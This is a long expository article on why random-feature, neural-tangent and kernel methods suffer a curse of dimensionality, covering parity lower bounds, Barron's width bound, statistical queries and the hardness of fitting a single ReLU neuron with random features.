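# The curse of dimensionality for random-feature, neural-tangent and kernel models

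## Random features, kernels and linearized networks

Random-feature models, neural-tangent models and kernel methods all fit data with a weighted sum of many fixed functions of the input, called features. The learner chooses the features before seeing any labels and then fits only the coefficients. Because the model is linear in the coefficients, fitting it with squared loss is a least-squares problem, and its error can be calculated exactly. Training an ordinary neural network also changes the features. Fixed-feature methods are older than modern deep learning, but they gained a second role as approximations to neural networks in 2018, when Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a very wide network, suitably scaled, behaves almost like a fixed-feature model throughout training.

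When inputs have a hundred coordinates or more, fixed-feature methods can need enormous numbers of features or samples to fit targets that look simple, such as a function of a single direction in the input space. The theorems that make this precise share one setting. There are n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input xᵢ is a vector of d real numbers and each label yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus independent noise, with f the unknown target. A learner returns a predictor f̂, whose test error is the average of (f(x) − f̂(x))² over a fresh input x, excluding label noise.

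### From a network to a linear model

A two-layer network with N neurons computes

f_NN(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), with i running from 1 to N.

Here ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input with a weight vector wᵢ, and the activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0). The vectors wᵢ form the first layer and the numbers aᵢ are the output weights, so the network has N(d + 1) parameters. The output is linear in the aᵢ but not in the wᵢ.

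Training starts from random values aᵢ⁰ and wᵢ⁰. If the parameters end up close to where they began, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the trained network well:

f_NN(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) σ(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩) + Σᵢ aᵢ⁰ ⟨wᵢ − wᵢ⁰, x⟩ σ′(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩),

where f₀ is the network at initialization and σ′ is the derivative of σ. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, give each of the two sums its own name, because they differ greatly in size.

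The first sum is the random-features model, RF. It consists of all functions Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) with the wᵢ frozen at random values and the aᵢ free, so it has N parameters. The second sum is the neural-tangent model, NT. It consists of all functions Σᵢ ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), where the wᵢ are again frozen and each bᵢ is a free vector of length d that absorbs the constant aᵢ⁰, so it has Nd parameters. With 1,000 neurons in dimension 100, RF has 1,000 parameters and NT has 100,000. Evaluating either model at a new input takes on the order of Nd operations, despite NT's extra parameters.

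Many authors use "neural tangent" for the RF and NT sums together. The distinction hardly matters in high dimension, because adding RF to NT raises the number of parameters only from Nd to Nd + N. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) note in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that the effect on the error is negligible for a generic activation. The starting function f₀ can also be removed by pairing every neuron with another that has the same wᵢ and the opposite aᵢ, so that the two cancel exactly at initialization.

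### When a wide network stays near its expansion

Nothing so far guarantees that the parameters stay close to their starting point. The argument that they can is easiest to follow on the training inputs alone. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, collects the n predictions into a vector z, multiplied by an output scale α, and writes J for the matrix of derivatives of the unscaled predictions with respect to the parameters. Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss ½‖z − y‖² then moves the predictions according to

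dz/dt = −α² J Jᵀ (z − y).

If J were constant, this would be the equation for ordinary least squares. Each component of the training error would shrink exponentially, and the smallest eigenvalue of J Jᵀ would set the slowest rate. This n × n matrix is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entries measure how similarly the network's outputs at two training inputs respond to a small change in the parameters.

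In a real network J changes as the parameters move, so the proof has to bound how far they move. Zhao shows that if the eigenvalues of J Jᵀ stay between s_min and s_max, the parameters travel a distance of at most √s_max · ‖z(0) − y‖ / (α s_min). With twinned neurons z(0) is zero, so the numerator does not grow with α, and a large α keeps the distance small. This bound assumes that the eigenvalues stay in range, which in turn depends on the movement being small. To avoid circularity, proofs take the longest time interval on which the eigenvalues stay in range and show that the movement during it is too small to push them out, so the interval never ends.

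Width can play the same role as α. With a prefactor of 1/√N, each neuron in a wide network needs to change only slightly for the output to change by a fixed amount. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that, under suitable conditions, the linearized and true networks then agree at a random test input as well as on the training data. This agreement is what makes lower bounds for linearized models relevant to trained networks. This regime, called "lazy" training, depends on the prefactor as well as the width. With a prefactor of 1/N instead, an infinitely wide network has a different limit, in which the first layer changes substantially. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states the general rule as a relationship between initialization scale, learning rate and width.

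The network width required for a guarantee depends heavily on the proof. An early guarantee for ReLU networks, in the survey that closes the *Six Lectures*, requires N of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Later work reduced the requirement to Nd of order n², and to n log n with a modified scaling and a special initialization. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a formally verified theorem for two-layer networks with twinned neurons, but the theorem requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons on the paper's small test cases, far more than anyone uses in practice.

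Whether a wide network stays close to its linearization also depends on the loss function. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) bounds the gap between the two by a power of log N divided by √N. But in classification without a penalty on the parameters, the outputs grow without limit and the network leaves the linearized regime. A small penalty restores that regime. Most of the lower bounds concern squared loss, which does not have this problem.

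### Kernels and kernel ridge regression

Any feature map φ, which sends an input x to a list of feature values φ(x), defines a kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which measures the similarity between two inputs. The list may be infinite, provided the inner product is finite. The kernel's function space H, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains every function of the form h(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where θ is a coefficient vector of finite length. The norm ‖h‖ is the length of the shortest θ that produces h.

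Kernel ridge regression, KRR, picks the function in H that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖h‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the price of a large norm. As λ shrinks to zero, and provided the kernel matrix is invertible, the solution tends to the smallest-norm function that passes through all the data. Minimizing over an infinite-dimensional space sounds hopeless, but the representer theorem reduces it to n numbers. The minimizer always has the form

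f̂(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n,

and for squared loss, as *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) sets out, the coefficients are c = (**K** + λnI)⁻¹y, where **K** is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and I is the identity matrix.

The proof uses the fact that the value of any h in H at a training input xᵢ equals the inner product, in H, of h with the function K(·, xᵢ). Every h is the sum of a linear combination of these n functions and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is therefore zero at every training input, so the minimizer has no remainder, because a nonzero one would increase the norm without changing the fit.

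A kernel predictor is thus a weighted sum of n functions, one centred on each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. This holds for other losses too, and it is why the sample size n limits a kernel method in much the same way as the number of neurons N limits RF. On inputs of equal length, many kernels depend only on the inner product, K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for some one-variable function h. The predictor Σᵢ cᵢ h(⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d) is then an RF model with n neurons whose frozen weights are rescaled training inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues use this identity to turn a bound on neurons into a bound on samples.

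RF turns into KRR as N grows. With the factor 1/√N in front of each feature, least squares on N random features with a penalty on the squared coefficients is exactly KRR for the kernel

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩).

This is an average of N independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it converges, for each pair of inputs, to the expected value of σ(⟨w, x⟩) σ(⟨w, x′⟩) over a random weight vector w. The same argument for NT gives the limit ⟨x, x′⟩/d times the expected value of σ′(⟨w, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x′⟩). Historically, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht started from kernels and developed random features as a substitute that takes less computation, because KRR requires inverting an n × n matrix. Convergence at each pair of inputs does not determine how large N must be when n and d also grow, which is a harder question.

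If the distribution of the random weights is rotationally invariant, both limiting kernels are too, meaning that rotating x and x′ together leaves the kernel's value unchanged. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth is also rotationally invariant if the initial weights in each layer are independent, centred Gaussians. A single theorem about rotationally invariant kernels therefore applies to many networks in the lazy regime. This invariance may also be a source of difficulty, because the kernel treats all input directions alike even when the target depends on only one.

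### Two sources of error

A fitted random-feature (RF) model can be inaccurate because its N features cannot express the target, or because n samples do not determine the right coefficients. Theorists isolate the first source of error by letting n go to infinity, and the second by letting N go to infinity.

With n infinite and N finite, the only error is the approximation error, which is the smallest average of (f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩))² over all choices of the coefficients aᵢ. It depends on the random draw of the wᵢ, and once they are drawn, no amount of data and no training algorithm for the output weights can reduce the error below it. With N infinite and n finite, the model is a kernel method and the error comes from the limited sample. The smallest error achievable by choosing the n coefficients cᵢ in the representer formula with full knowledge of f is also a lower bound for every method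 that returns a predictor of that form, including KRR.

For ridge regression on random features, Misiakiewicz and Montanari state that the test error is the larger of the approximation error and the finite-sample error, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. This assumes inputs uniform on a sphere, a generic activation, a small enough penalty, and values of n and N that are far from each other and from whole powers of d. When N is close to n, the error can peak, an effect known as double descent. Away from such peaks, the smaller of n and N determines the test error.

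### Splitting a function by degree

Theorems about which targets are hard must assume a distribution for the inputs, usually the uniform distribution on the sphere of radius √d or the standard Gaussian on ℝ^d. The two nearly coincide in high dimension, because the length of a standard Gaussian vector is close to √d with high probability. In both cases ⟨w, x⟩ has variance one for any unit vector w, so the inputs to the activation are typically of order one.

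Under either distribution, every square-integrable function f is a sum f₍₀₎ + f₍₁₎ + f₍₂₎ + …, where the degree-ℓ part f₍ℓ₎ is a polynomial of degree ℓ that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Because the parts are orthogonal, the average of f², called its mass, is the sum of the masses of the parts. A method that recovers the parts up to degree ℓ and nothing else has a test error equal to the mass of f above degree ℓ. With Gaussian inputs, even the cubic f(x) = x₁³ has a degree-1 part, 3x₁, in addition to its degree-3 part, x₁³ − 3x₁. The linear part accounts for 9 of the total mass of 15.

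The lower bounds depend on the number of independent polynomials of each degree. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! monomials of degree ℓ in d variables when d is much larger than ℓ. On the sphere, the exact dimension of the degree-ℓ space is slightly smaller because x₁² + … + x_d² is constant there. For d = 100, the dimension is 100 for degree one, 5,049 for degree two, 171,600 for degree three and 4,416,225 for degree four. A linear space of smaller dimension cannot contain all the polynomials of that degree. This count alone does not rule out any particular polynomial, since a one-dimensional space can be chosen to contain any given function. The sharper theorems rely on random features or a symmetric kernel, so that no polynomial of a given degree is favoured over its rotations.

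For functions of one variable, the corresponding tool is the Hermite polynomials Heₖ, which are mutually uncorrelated when evaluated at a standard Gaussian variable G. The first few are He₀(t) = 1, He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1 and He₃(t) = t³ − 3t. The k-th Hermite coefficient of a function g is μₖ = E[g(G) Heₖ(G)], and g(t) = Σₖ (μₖ/k!) Heₖ(t). The mass of g at degree k is μₖ²/k!.

These coefficients describe the activation as well as the target. If the activation's coefficient at some degree is zero, its features cannot fit the part of the target at that degree, however many features there are. The ReLU, for example, equals t/2 + |t|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so RF with plain ReLU neurons cannot fit any odd degree from three upwards. For this reason, Ghorbani and colleagues run their simulations with a shifted ReLU, max(t − 0.5, 0), and the theorems that guarantee a good fit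 assume nonzero coefficients up to the degree in question.

### Single-index targets

The standard test case is the single-index target f(x) = g(⟨w, x⟩), where w is an unknown unit vector and the link function g takes one variable. Statisticians also call this a "ridge function", a term unrelated to ridge regression. Describing it takes about d numbers for w and a few more for g. A multi-index target depends on x only through its projections onto a few unknown directions.

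The link function g determines the degree decomposition of f. With Gaussian inputs, the degree-k part of f is (μₖ/k!) Heₖ(⟨w, x⟩), with mass μₖ²/k!. On the sphere, this holds in the limit of large d. Unless g is a polynomial, f has some mass above every degree, so a method limited to any fixed degree keeps a positive error.

The size of that error depends on g. If the target is a single ReLU neuron, 32% of its mass is at degree zero, 50% at degree one, 16% at degree two, and a little over 2% at higher degrees, so a degree-2 fit would already look quite good. If g = He₃, all the mass is at degree three, and a degree-2 fit does no better than predicting zero everywhere. The error is bounded away from zero in both cases, so a lower bound of this kind means little unless one knows how the target's mass is distributed across degrees.

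### What "curse of dimensionality" means here

In classical statistics, the curse of dimensionality refers to the difficulty of estimating smooth functions. If we know only that a function f of d variables has s bounded derivatives, the best squared error any method can guarantee from n samples shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the error takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data. Reaching a fixed small error requires n exponential in d.

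That curse arises because the class of targets is so large that every learner fails on some of them. In the results on linearized models, the difficulty comes from the method. The targets are simple, and other methods can learn many of them efficiently. For suitable activations, for example, gradient descent on one neuron recovers a single-neuron target from about d log d samples. A fixed-feature method may need a number of features or samples that is a high power of d, or exponential in d, to learn the same target.

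Several of these results also hold for each given target, whereas the classical rate describes the worst case over a class. Ghorbani and colleagues start from the sizes that occur in practice, with d at least 100 and n between 10⁴ and 10⁸. These sample sizes are not exponential in d (for d = 100, they range from d² to d⁴), so the researchers let n grow as a fixed power of d and study the smallest error a kernel method can reach.

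## Why a fixed set of features cannot fit many unrelated functions

A method with r fixed features can return only linear combinations of them, so its outputs lie in a space of dimension at most r. Mutually uncorrelated functions are orthogonal, so if a family contains many more than r of them, this space is far from most of the family. This gives the simplest lower bound on fixed-feature methods, and it requires no assumptions about the activation, the kernel or the smoothness of the target.

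### The theorem

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) states the result for any Hilbert space. Here the space consists of square-integrable functions of a random input x, and the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x). We call ‖f‖² the mass of f.

Take M functions φ₁, …, φ_M, each of mass one. Let W be a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. W may be random, but it must not depend on which φᵢ is the target. For each φᵢ, find the smallest squared error that any member of W achieves, and let ε be the average of these errors over all M functions and over the randomness in W. Then

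E[dim W] ≥ (1 − ε) M / (1 + κ), where κ = √( Σ ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩² ) and the sum is over all pairs i ≠ j.

The number κ measures how much the functions overlap. If they are orthogonal, κ is zero and the dimension must be at least (1 − ε)M. This bound cannot be improved for orthogonal functions, because the span of r of them fits those r perfectly and the rest not at all, so the average error is exactly 1 − r/M. At ε = 1 the bound is zero, which is correct because predicting zero everywhere gives an average error of 1.

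### The proof

Fix one draw of W, let D be its dimension, and choose an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_D. The best approximation to φᵢ within W is the orthogonal projection Πφᵢ. By Pythagoras, its squared error is 1 − ‖Πφᵢ‖². The squared length of a projection is the sum of its squared coordinates, so

Σᵢ ‖Πφᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σₖ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩² = Σₖ Σᵢ ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩².

With the sums swapped, the inner sum on the right is the total amount that a single direction uₖ captures across all M functions. For orthonormal functions, Bessel's inequality limits this total to ‖uₖ‖² = 1. For nearly orthogonal functions, the limit is 1 + κ. The D directions therefore capture at most D(1 + κ), so the average squared error is at least 1 − D(1 + κ)/M. Averaging over the draw of W replaces D with the expected dimension, and rearranging gives the theorem.

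The limit 1 + κ comes from an inequality that Ralph Boas proved in 1941 and Richard Bellman proved independently in 1944. As Dragomir (2003), in *On the Boas-Bellman Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, states it, any g and φ₁, …, φ_M satisfy

Σᵢ ⟨g, φᵢ⟩² ≤ ‖g‖² ( maxᵢ ‖φᵢ‖² + κ ).

Hsu's note has ⟨g, g⟩² and ⟨φᵢ, φᵢ⟩² where it should have ‖g‖² and ‖φᵢ‖². The inequality is false as printed. For example, if the φᵢ are orthonormal and g = φ₁/2, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1/16. The error does not affect the theorem, because the proof applies the inequality only to unit vectors.

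To prove the correct version, let cᵢ = ⟨g, φᵢ⟩ and S = Σᵢ cᵢ². Then S = ⟨g, Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ⟩, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S² ≤ ‖g‖² ‖Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ‖². Expanding the last factor gives the diagonal terms cᵢ²‖φᵢ‖² and the cross terms cᵢcⱼ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩ with i ≠ j. The diagonal terms sum to at most S · maxᵢ ‖φᵢ‖², and the cross terms sum to at most Sκ by Cauchy–Schwarz over the pairs (i, j). Dividing by S gives S ≤ ‖g‖² (maxᵢ ‖φᵢ‖² + κ).

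Because κ adds up the overlaps of all pairs, many small overlaps can make the bound weak. If every pair has inner product 0.01, κ is about 0.01M, and the lower bound on the dimension never exceeds 100, however large M is. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, avoid this weakness of the inequality by measuring overlap with the smallest eigenvalue λ of the M × M matrix of inner products, which gives a lower bound of (1 − ε/λ)M. In the example λ is 0.99, so this bound is close to (1 − ε)M.

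### Kernels and parity functions

By the representer theorem, a kernel predictor lies in the span of the n functions K(·, xᵢ). If the inputs are a random sample, this span does not depend on the target. It can therefore serve as W, with dimension at most n, and a kernel method that guarantees an expected squared error of at most ε on each of M orthonormal functions needs

n ≥ (1 − ε) M.

The bound holds even with noiseless labels and unlimited computing power. Kamath and colleagues point out that the representer theorem applies to every rule that trades training loss against the norm, including the rule that picks the smallest-norm function fitting all the data. The bound therefore holds for all of these rules. By the same dimension count, RF needs N ≥ (1 − ε)M neurons, and NT, with its Nd parameters, needs Nd ≥ (1 − ε)M. Using the labels to choose among ten kernels gains at most a factor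 of ten, because the ten spans together have dimension at most 10n.

Parity functions form a very large orthonormal family. Let each input be a string of d signs, x ∈ {−1, 1}^d, with all 2^d strings equally likely. For a set S of coordinates, the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the xᵢ with i in S. It equals 1 if an even number of those coordinates are −1, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d parities, one for each S, and d!/(k!(d − k)!) of them involve exactly k coordinates.

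Each parity has mass one because its square is always 1. Two different parities are uncorrelated. In the product χ_S χ_T, every coordinate that S and T share appears twice and cancels, leaving the parity of the coordinates that belong to only one of the sets. There is at least one such coordinate because S and T differ, and it is a fair random sign, so the product averages to zero.

For d = 50, there are 19,600 parities of three coordinates. To guarantee a squared error of 0.1 on all of them, a kernel method needs at least 0.9 × 19,600 = 17,640 samples. For all 2⁵⁰ parities, it needs about 10¹⁵ samples. With 1,000 samples, the average squared error on the three-coordinate parities is at least 0.949, only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

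The data contain far more information than this. Checking all 19,600 candidates against 30 noiseless random examples finds the right one with probability above 99.99%, because each wrong parity agrees with all 30 labels with probability only 2⁻³⁰. For parities of any size, each noiseless label gives one linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown set S, so Gaussian elimination finds S from slightly more than d random examples.

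### Choosing the inputs in advance

The argument for kernels works for any inputs, random or not, as long as they are fixed before the learner sees any labels. Hsu connects this to learning with membership queries, in which the learner picks inputs and asks for their labels. If the queries are non-adaptive, meaning the learner must pick all the inputs before seeing any labels, a kernel method still needs (1 − ε)2^d queries to learn every parity. If later inputs may depend on earlier labels, the span depends on the target and the proof no longer applies.

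Such queries make parities easy for other algorithms. An algorithm can query the all-ones string, whose label is always 1, and then the d strings that have a single −1. The label of the string with −1 in position i is −1 exactly when i belongs to S, so for d = 50 these 51 queries are enough to identify the target. The lecture notes of Du and Wan (2022), *Lecture 12*, give a similar separation, which they credit to Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. In that example, any kernel method needs at least 2^(d−1) samples to reach a squared error of 1/9, while a simple procedure needs d.

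Queries also overcome random errors in the labels. To test whether i belongs to S, pick a random string, flip its i-th sign, and multiply the labels of the two strings. Without errors, the product is −1 exactly when i is in S. If each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, the product is still right more often than not, so a majority vote over enough fresh pairs gives the correct answer with high probability. On the order of d log d queries suffice for all coordinates, and the learner can choose every string in advance. Hsu reports that no efficient algorithm is known for learning from random examples with such errors, and that researchers conjecture there is none. For parities of k coordinates, Vitaly Feldman showed in 2007 that a polynomial-time algorithm needs only a number of non-adaptive queries polynomial in k and log d, which is far below d when k is small.

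The point about queries goes back to a 2020 talk by Sébastien Bubeck, following Allen-Zhu and Li. Better inputs do not help kernels learn parities, so uninformative random examples cannot be the only reason kernels fail. The cause must be that kernels are restricted to a span fixed in advance.

### Barron's width bound

The averaging argument is much older than the theory of linearized networks. Barron (1993) used it in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* to compare fixed and adjustable features. His targets are the functions whose Fourier transform f̂ satisfies ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ C, where ω is the frequency. This bound limits how strongly the functions can oscillate.

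For this class, Barron proved that a two-layer network with N sigmoidal neurons (smooth or sharp steps from 0 to 1), whose weights may depend on the target, can reach a squared error of order C²/N. The proof represents the target as an average over infinitely many neurons and then samples N of them from a distribution that depends on the target. RF also samples its neurons, but from a distribution fixed beforehand.

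For fixed features, the relevant quantity is the Kolmogorov width. Choose any N functions, find the target in the class that lies farthest from their span, and record the distance. The width is the smallest distance that any choice of N functions can achieve. Barron showed that for inputs uniform on the cube [0, 1]^d it is at least

c C / (d N^(1/d)),

where c is a universal constant.

The proof uses a lemma that at least one member of any orthonormal basis of a 2N-dimensional space lies at squared distance 1/2 or more from a given N-dimensional space. This is Hsu's theorem with M = 2N. For the 2N functions, Barron took cosines cos(2π⟨k, x⟩) with vectors k of non-negative integers, starting from the lowest frequencies, and scaled each one down until it satisfied the Fourier condition. In high dimension, so many vectors have low frequency that 2N of them fit below a frequency of order d N^(1/d).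 The cosines therefore need little scaling down, and at least one remains far from any given N-dimensional space.

The square of the lower bound falls like N^(−2/d). For d = 100, halving it takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many fixed functions, whereas doubling the number of neurons halves Barron's bound for adjustable networks. This comparison concerns only how fast the bounds fall. The lower bound on the error can be small when C is moderate, because it contains a factor of 1/d, and Barron warns that C may grow exponentially with d for some targets. He also left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find a network that achieves his bound.

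Other smoothness classes contain fewer orthogonal functions and are easier for fixed features. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) studied L-Lipschitz targets, whose value changes by at most L per unit of distance, on the cube [−1, 1]^d. They used the orthonormal sine waves √2 sin(π⟨k, x⟩), where k is an integer vector. Reaching a root-mean-square error δ requires at least a quarter as many random ReLU features as there are integer vectors of length up to L/(18δ). The square of a similar count, times a polynomial factor, is enough. Both bounds are polynomial in d when L/δ is fixed and exponential in d when L²/δ² grows in proportion to d. For this class, counting orthogonal functions therefore predicts the number of features needed up to a constant factor in the exponent.

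### The link to statistical queries

A parallel line of work in learning theory began with statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which ask for averages of functions of x and y instead of seeing individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Michael Kearns, who introduced the model, showed that such algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities under uniform inputs. Blum, Furst and colleagues generalized his argument in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), according to *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009). Their criterion for when SQ algorithms can do slightly better than guessing is the size of the largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class.

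Bessel's inequality explains why the same number matters for SQ algorithms and for kernels. Each query in effect measures the target's correlation with some function q of mass at most one. At most 1/τ² of the parities can correlate with q by more than τ in absolute value. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so a query answered with zero eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.01 and d = 50, that is 10,000 out of 10¹⁵. Kamath and colleagues make the connection to kernels explicit by showing that if a class contains t functions of mass one whose pairwise correlations have size at most 1/(2t), fixed features need dimension at least (1 − 2ε)t to reach squared error ε on all of them. Gaussian elimination escapes the SQ bound because it uses individual labels exactly. Gradient descent on a network is closer to the SQ model, so its success on parities is a separate question.

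### From a class to a single target

The theorem bounds the average error over a family of functions. It doesn't show that any single function is hard to fit, since a known target can itself be used as a feature. With 1,000 features, one can fit any 1,000 parities. But because the squared errors average at least 1 − N/M, no choice of 1,000 features brings the squared error below 0.1 for more than 1,111 of the 19,600 three-coordinate parities.

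The bound also depends on squared loss. The predictor 0.01χ_S has a squared error of 0.98, yet its sign is always right, so a large squared error does not rule out good classification. Kamath and colleagues show that if a comparable bound for classification error grew faster than any polynomial in d, for parities or another explicit class, it would imply strong lower bounds on a type of circuit with two layers of threshold gates, which complexity theorists had long sought without success. They prove a much weaker result for classification. For the d functions x₁, …, x_d, any error below one half requires a dimension proportional to d, although a learner that searches over these functions directly needs only about log d samples.

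If the distribution of the frozen weights stays the same when the coordinates are permuted, as it does for independent Gaussian weights, random features fit x₁x₂x₃ no better, in expectation, than any other three-coordinate parity. The lower bound on the average error therefore also applies to this single function. For d = 50, the symmetric version of the theorem in Hsu and colleagues implies that the expected squared error of RF on x₁x₂x₃ is at least 1 − N/19,600. By the same reasoning, a rotationally invariant kernel with uniformly random sign inputs needs at least 17,640 samples to guarantee an expected error of 0.1 on this function.

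Hsu and colleagues use the same symmetry to construct an explicit target on the cube [−1, 1]^d, √2 sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)), which depends on a single direction of the input. Permuting the coordinates turns it into one of d!/(ℓ!(d − ℓ)!) orthonormal sine waves, all equally hard for random ReLU features to approximate. With d = 50 and ℓ = 25, reaching a squared error of 1/16 with probability at least one half requires more than 3 × 10¹³ neurons. The target equals √2 sin(π√ℓ ⟨w, x⟩) for a unit vector w, so its link function oscillates faster when ℓ grows with the dimension.

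## A single neuron that needs exponentially many random features

Hsu and colleagues proved that random features have difficulty fitting an oscillating function, a sine wave that depends on one direction of the input. A ReLU neuron also depends on one direction but is simpler, since it is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved that fitting a single ReLU neuron can still take exponentially many random features or exponentially large coefficients. They chose this target because gradient descent on a single neuron can learn it from Gaussian inputs. A theory in which the features stay at their random initial values therefore does not explain this easy case of learning.

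### The two theorems

Both theorems assume standard Gaussian inputs and a target of the form

f(x) = [⟨w\*, x⟩ + b\*]₊,

where [t]₊ is short for max(t, 0) and the number b\* is called the bias. The predictor is Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(x), with N features. Its coefficients uᵢ may depend on the target in any way, so more data cannot help. The features come from a distribution fixed beforehand, and each must have a root-mean-square value of at most exp(c₂d). The numbers c₂ and c₃ are positive universal constants, and d has to be large enough.

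In the first theorem the features have the form fᵢ(Wx), where the rows of the matrix W are random unit vectors. RF fits this description, and so does a random network of any depth whose first layer is such a matrix. Yehudai and Shamir state that some bias b\*, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, makes the following true for every vector w\* of length d³. With high probability over W, a squared error of 1/50 or less requires

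N · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d) / (200d⁴).

The second theorem drops the assumption about the form of the features and allows any joint distribution over N functions. The same inequality follows, but only for some w\* of length d³, which may depend on the distribution. This version covers NT with ReLU neurons, whose features are the coordinates xⱼ multiplied by the indicator of a random half-space. It also covers kernel methods, with n in place of N.

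The weaker quantifier in the second theorem is unavoidable, since a known target can itself serve as a feature. In the first theorem nobody has to pick a bad direction. Rotating W and w\* together changes nothing, since neither the Gaussian inputs nor the rows of W favour any direction, and so all directions are equally hard. (The introduction to the paper gives the length of w\* as d², but the theorems and their proofs use d³.)

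A linear target gives the simplest example of this symmetry's effect. Suppose the target is ⟨w\*, x⟩ with w\* of length one, and the features are ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ for N random directions wᵢ. Every combination of these features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of the wᵢ. For N up to d, that span captures a fraction N/d of w\* on average, so the expected squared error is 1 − N/d. Yehudai and Shamir prove that with N ≤ d/2 the error is at least 1/4, except with exponentially small probability, however large the coefficients are. A linear target therefore needs about d random features, where one well-chosen feature would do. A steep ReLU neuron needs exponentially many because such neurons can be combined into waves, and in d dimensions there are exponentially many nearly uncorrelated waves.

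### From a ramp to a wave

The proof starts by assembling ReLUs into a zigzag function of one variable,

ψ(t) = [t + a]₊ − 2[t + a − 2]₊ + 2[t + a − 4]₊ − … − 2[t − a]₊ − 1, with a = 6d² + 1.

The first term starts a ramp of slope 1 at t = −a, and each later term reverses the slope. The function therefore oscillates between −1 and 1 with period 4 on the interval from −a to a. It uses 6d² + 2 ReLUs, and its coefficients are at most 2 in absolute value.

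Let w be a vector of length d, and consider ψ(⟨w, x⟩). The inner product has standard deviation d, so its typical values range over many periods of the zigzag. It almost never reaches the ends of the zigzag, which are about 6d standard deviations from the centre. The function has mass at least 1/6.

Two such waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated, and a calculation with pure sines shows why. If u and v both have length R and the angle between them is θ, the average of sin⟨u, x⟩ sin⟨v, x⟩ over Gaussian inputs is exactly

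exp(−R²) sinh(R² cos θ).

At an angle of 60° and R = 1, the two sines have a correlation coefficient of 0.44, close to the 0.5 of the linear functions ⟨u, x⟩ and ⟨v, x⟩. At R = 10 the coefficient is about 2 × 10⁻²², because both waves go through several periods over the range of typical inputs and the positive and negative values of their product almost cancel.

The next step concerns an arbitrary fixed function h, which will play the part of a feature. If w is a random vector of length d, then

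E_w ⟨h, ψ(⟨w, ·⟩)⟩² ≤ 20‖h‖² exp(−cd)

for a universal constant c. Yehudai and Shamir derive this from a lemma in Shamir's earlier work on the hardness of learning neural networks. One can see the reason in terms of frequencies. The wave ψ(⟨w, x⟩) contains only frequencies that are multiples of w, up to a small blur from the Gaussian weighting of the inputs. In high dimension the blurred spots for different directions hardly overlap, so h cannot have much of its mass in more than a tiny fraction of them. It is Bessel's inequality again, with a continuum of waves in place of a finite list of functions.

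So each feature has an exponentially small correlation with the wave in a typical direction. By Markov's inequality and a union bound, this holds for all N features at once with probability at least 1 − N exp(−c₃d). The correlation of the combination Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ with the wave is then at most N · maxᵢ |uᵢ| · exp(−c₃d). Unless N · maxᵢ |uᵢ| is exponentially large, the combination is nearly orthogonal to the wave and does little better than predicting zero.

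The proof then uses the wave to show that a single neuron is hard to fit. If the features could fit each of the 6d² + 2 ReLUs in the zigzag with moderate coefficients, adding up those fits would give a fit to the wave, which is impossible. So at least one ReLU can't be fit this way, but because the errors of some 6d² terms can add up, the argument only guarantees a squared error of order 1/d⁴ or more for that neuron. The proof raises this bound to a constant by multiplying the neuron by a factor of order d². Since [st]₊ = s[t]₊ for positive s, the result is still a ReLU neuron, with weights of length about d³ instead of d and a bias of up to order d⁴ instead of d².

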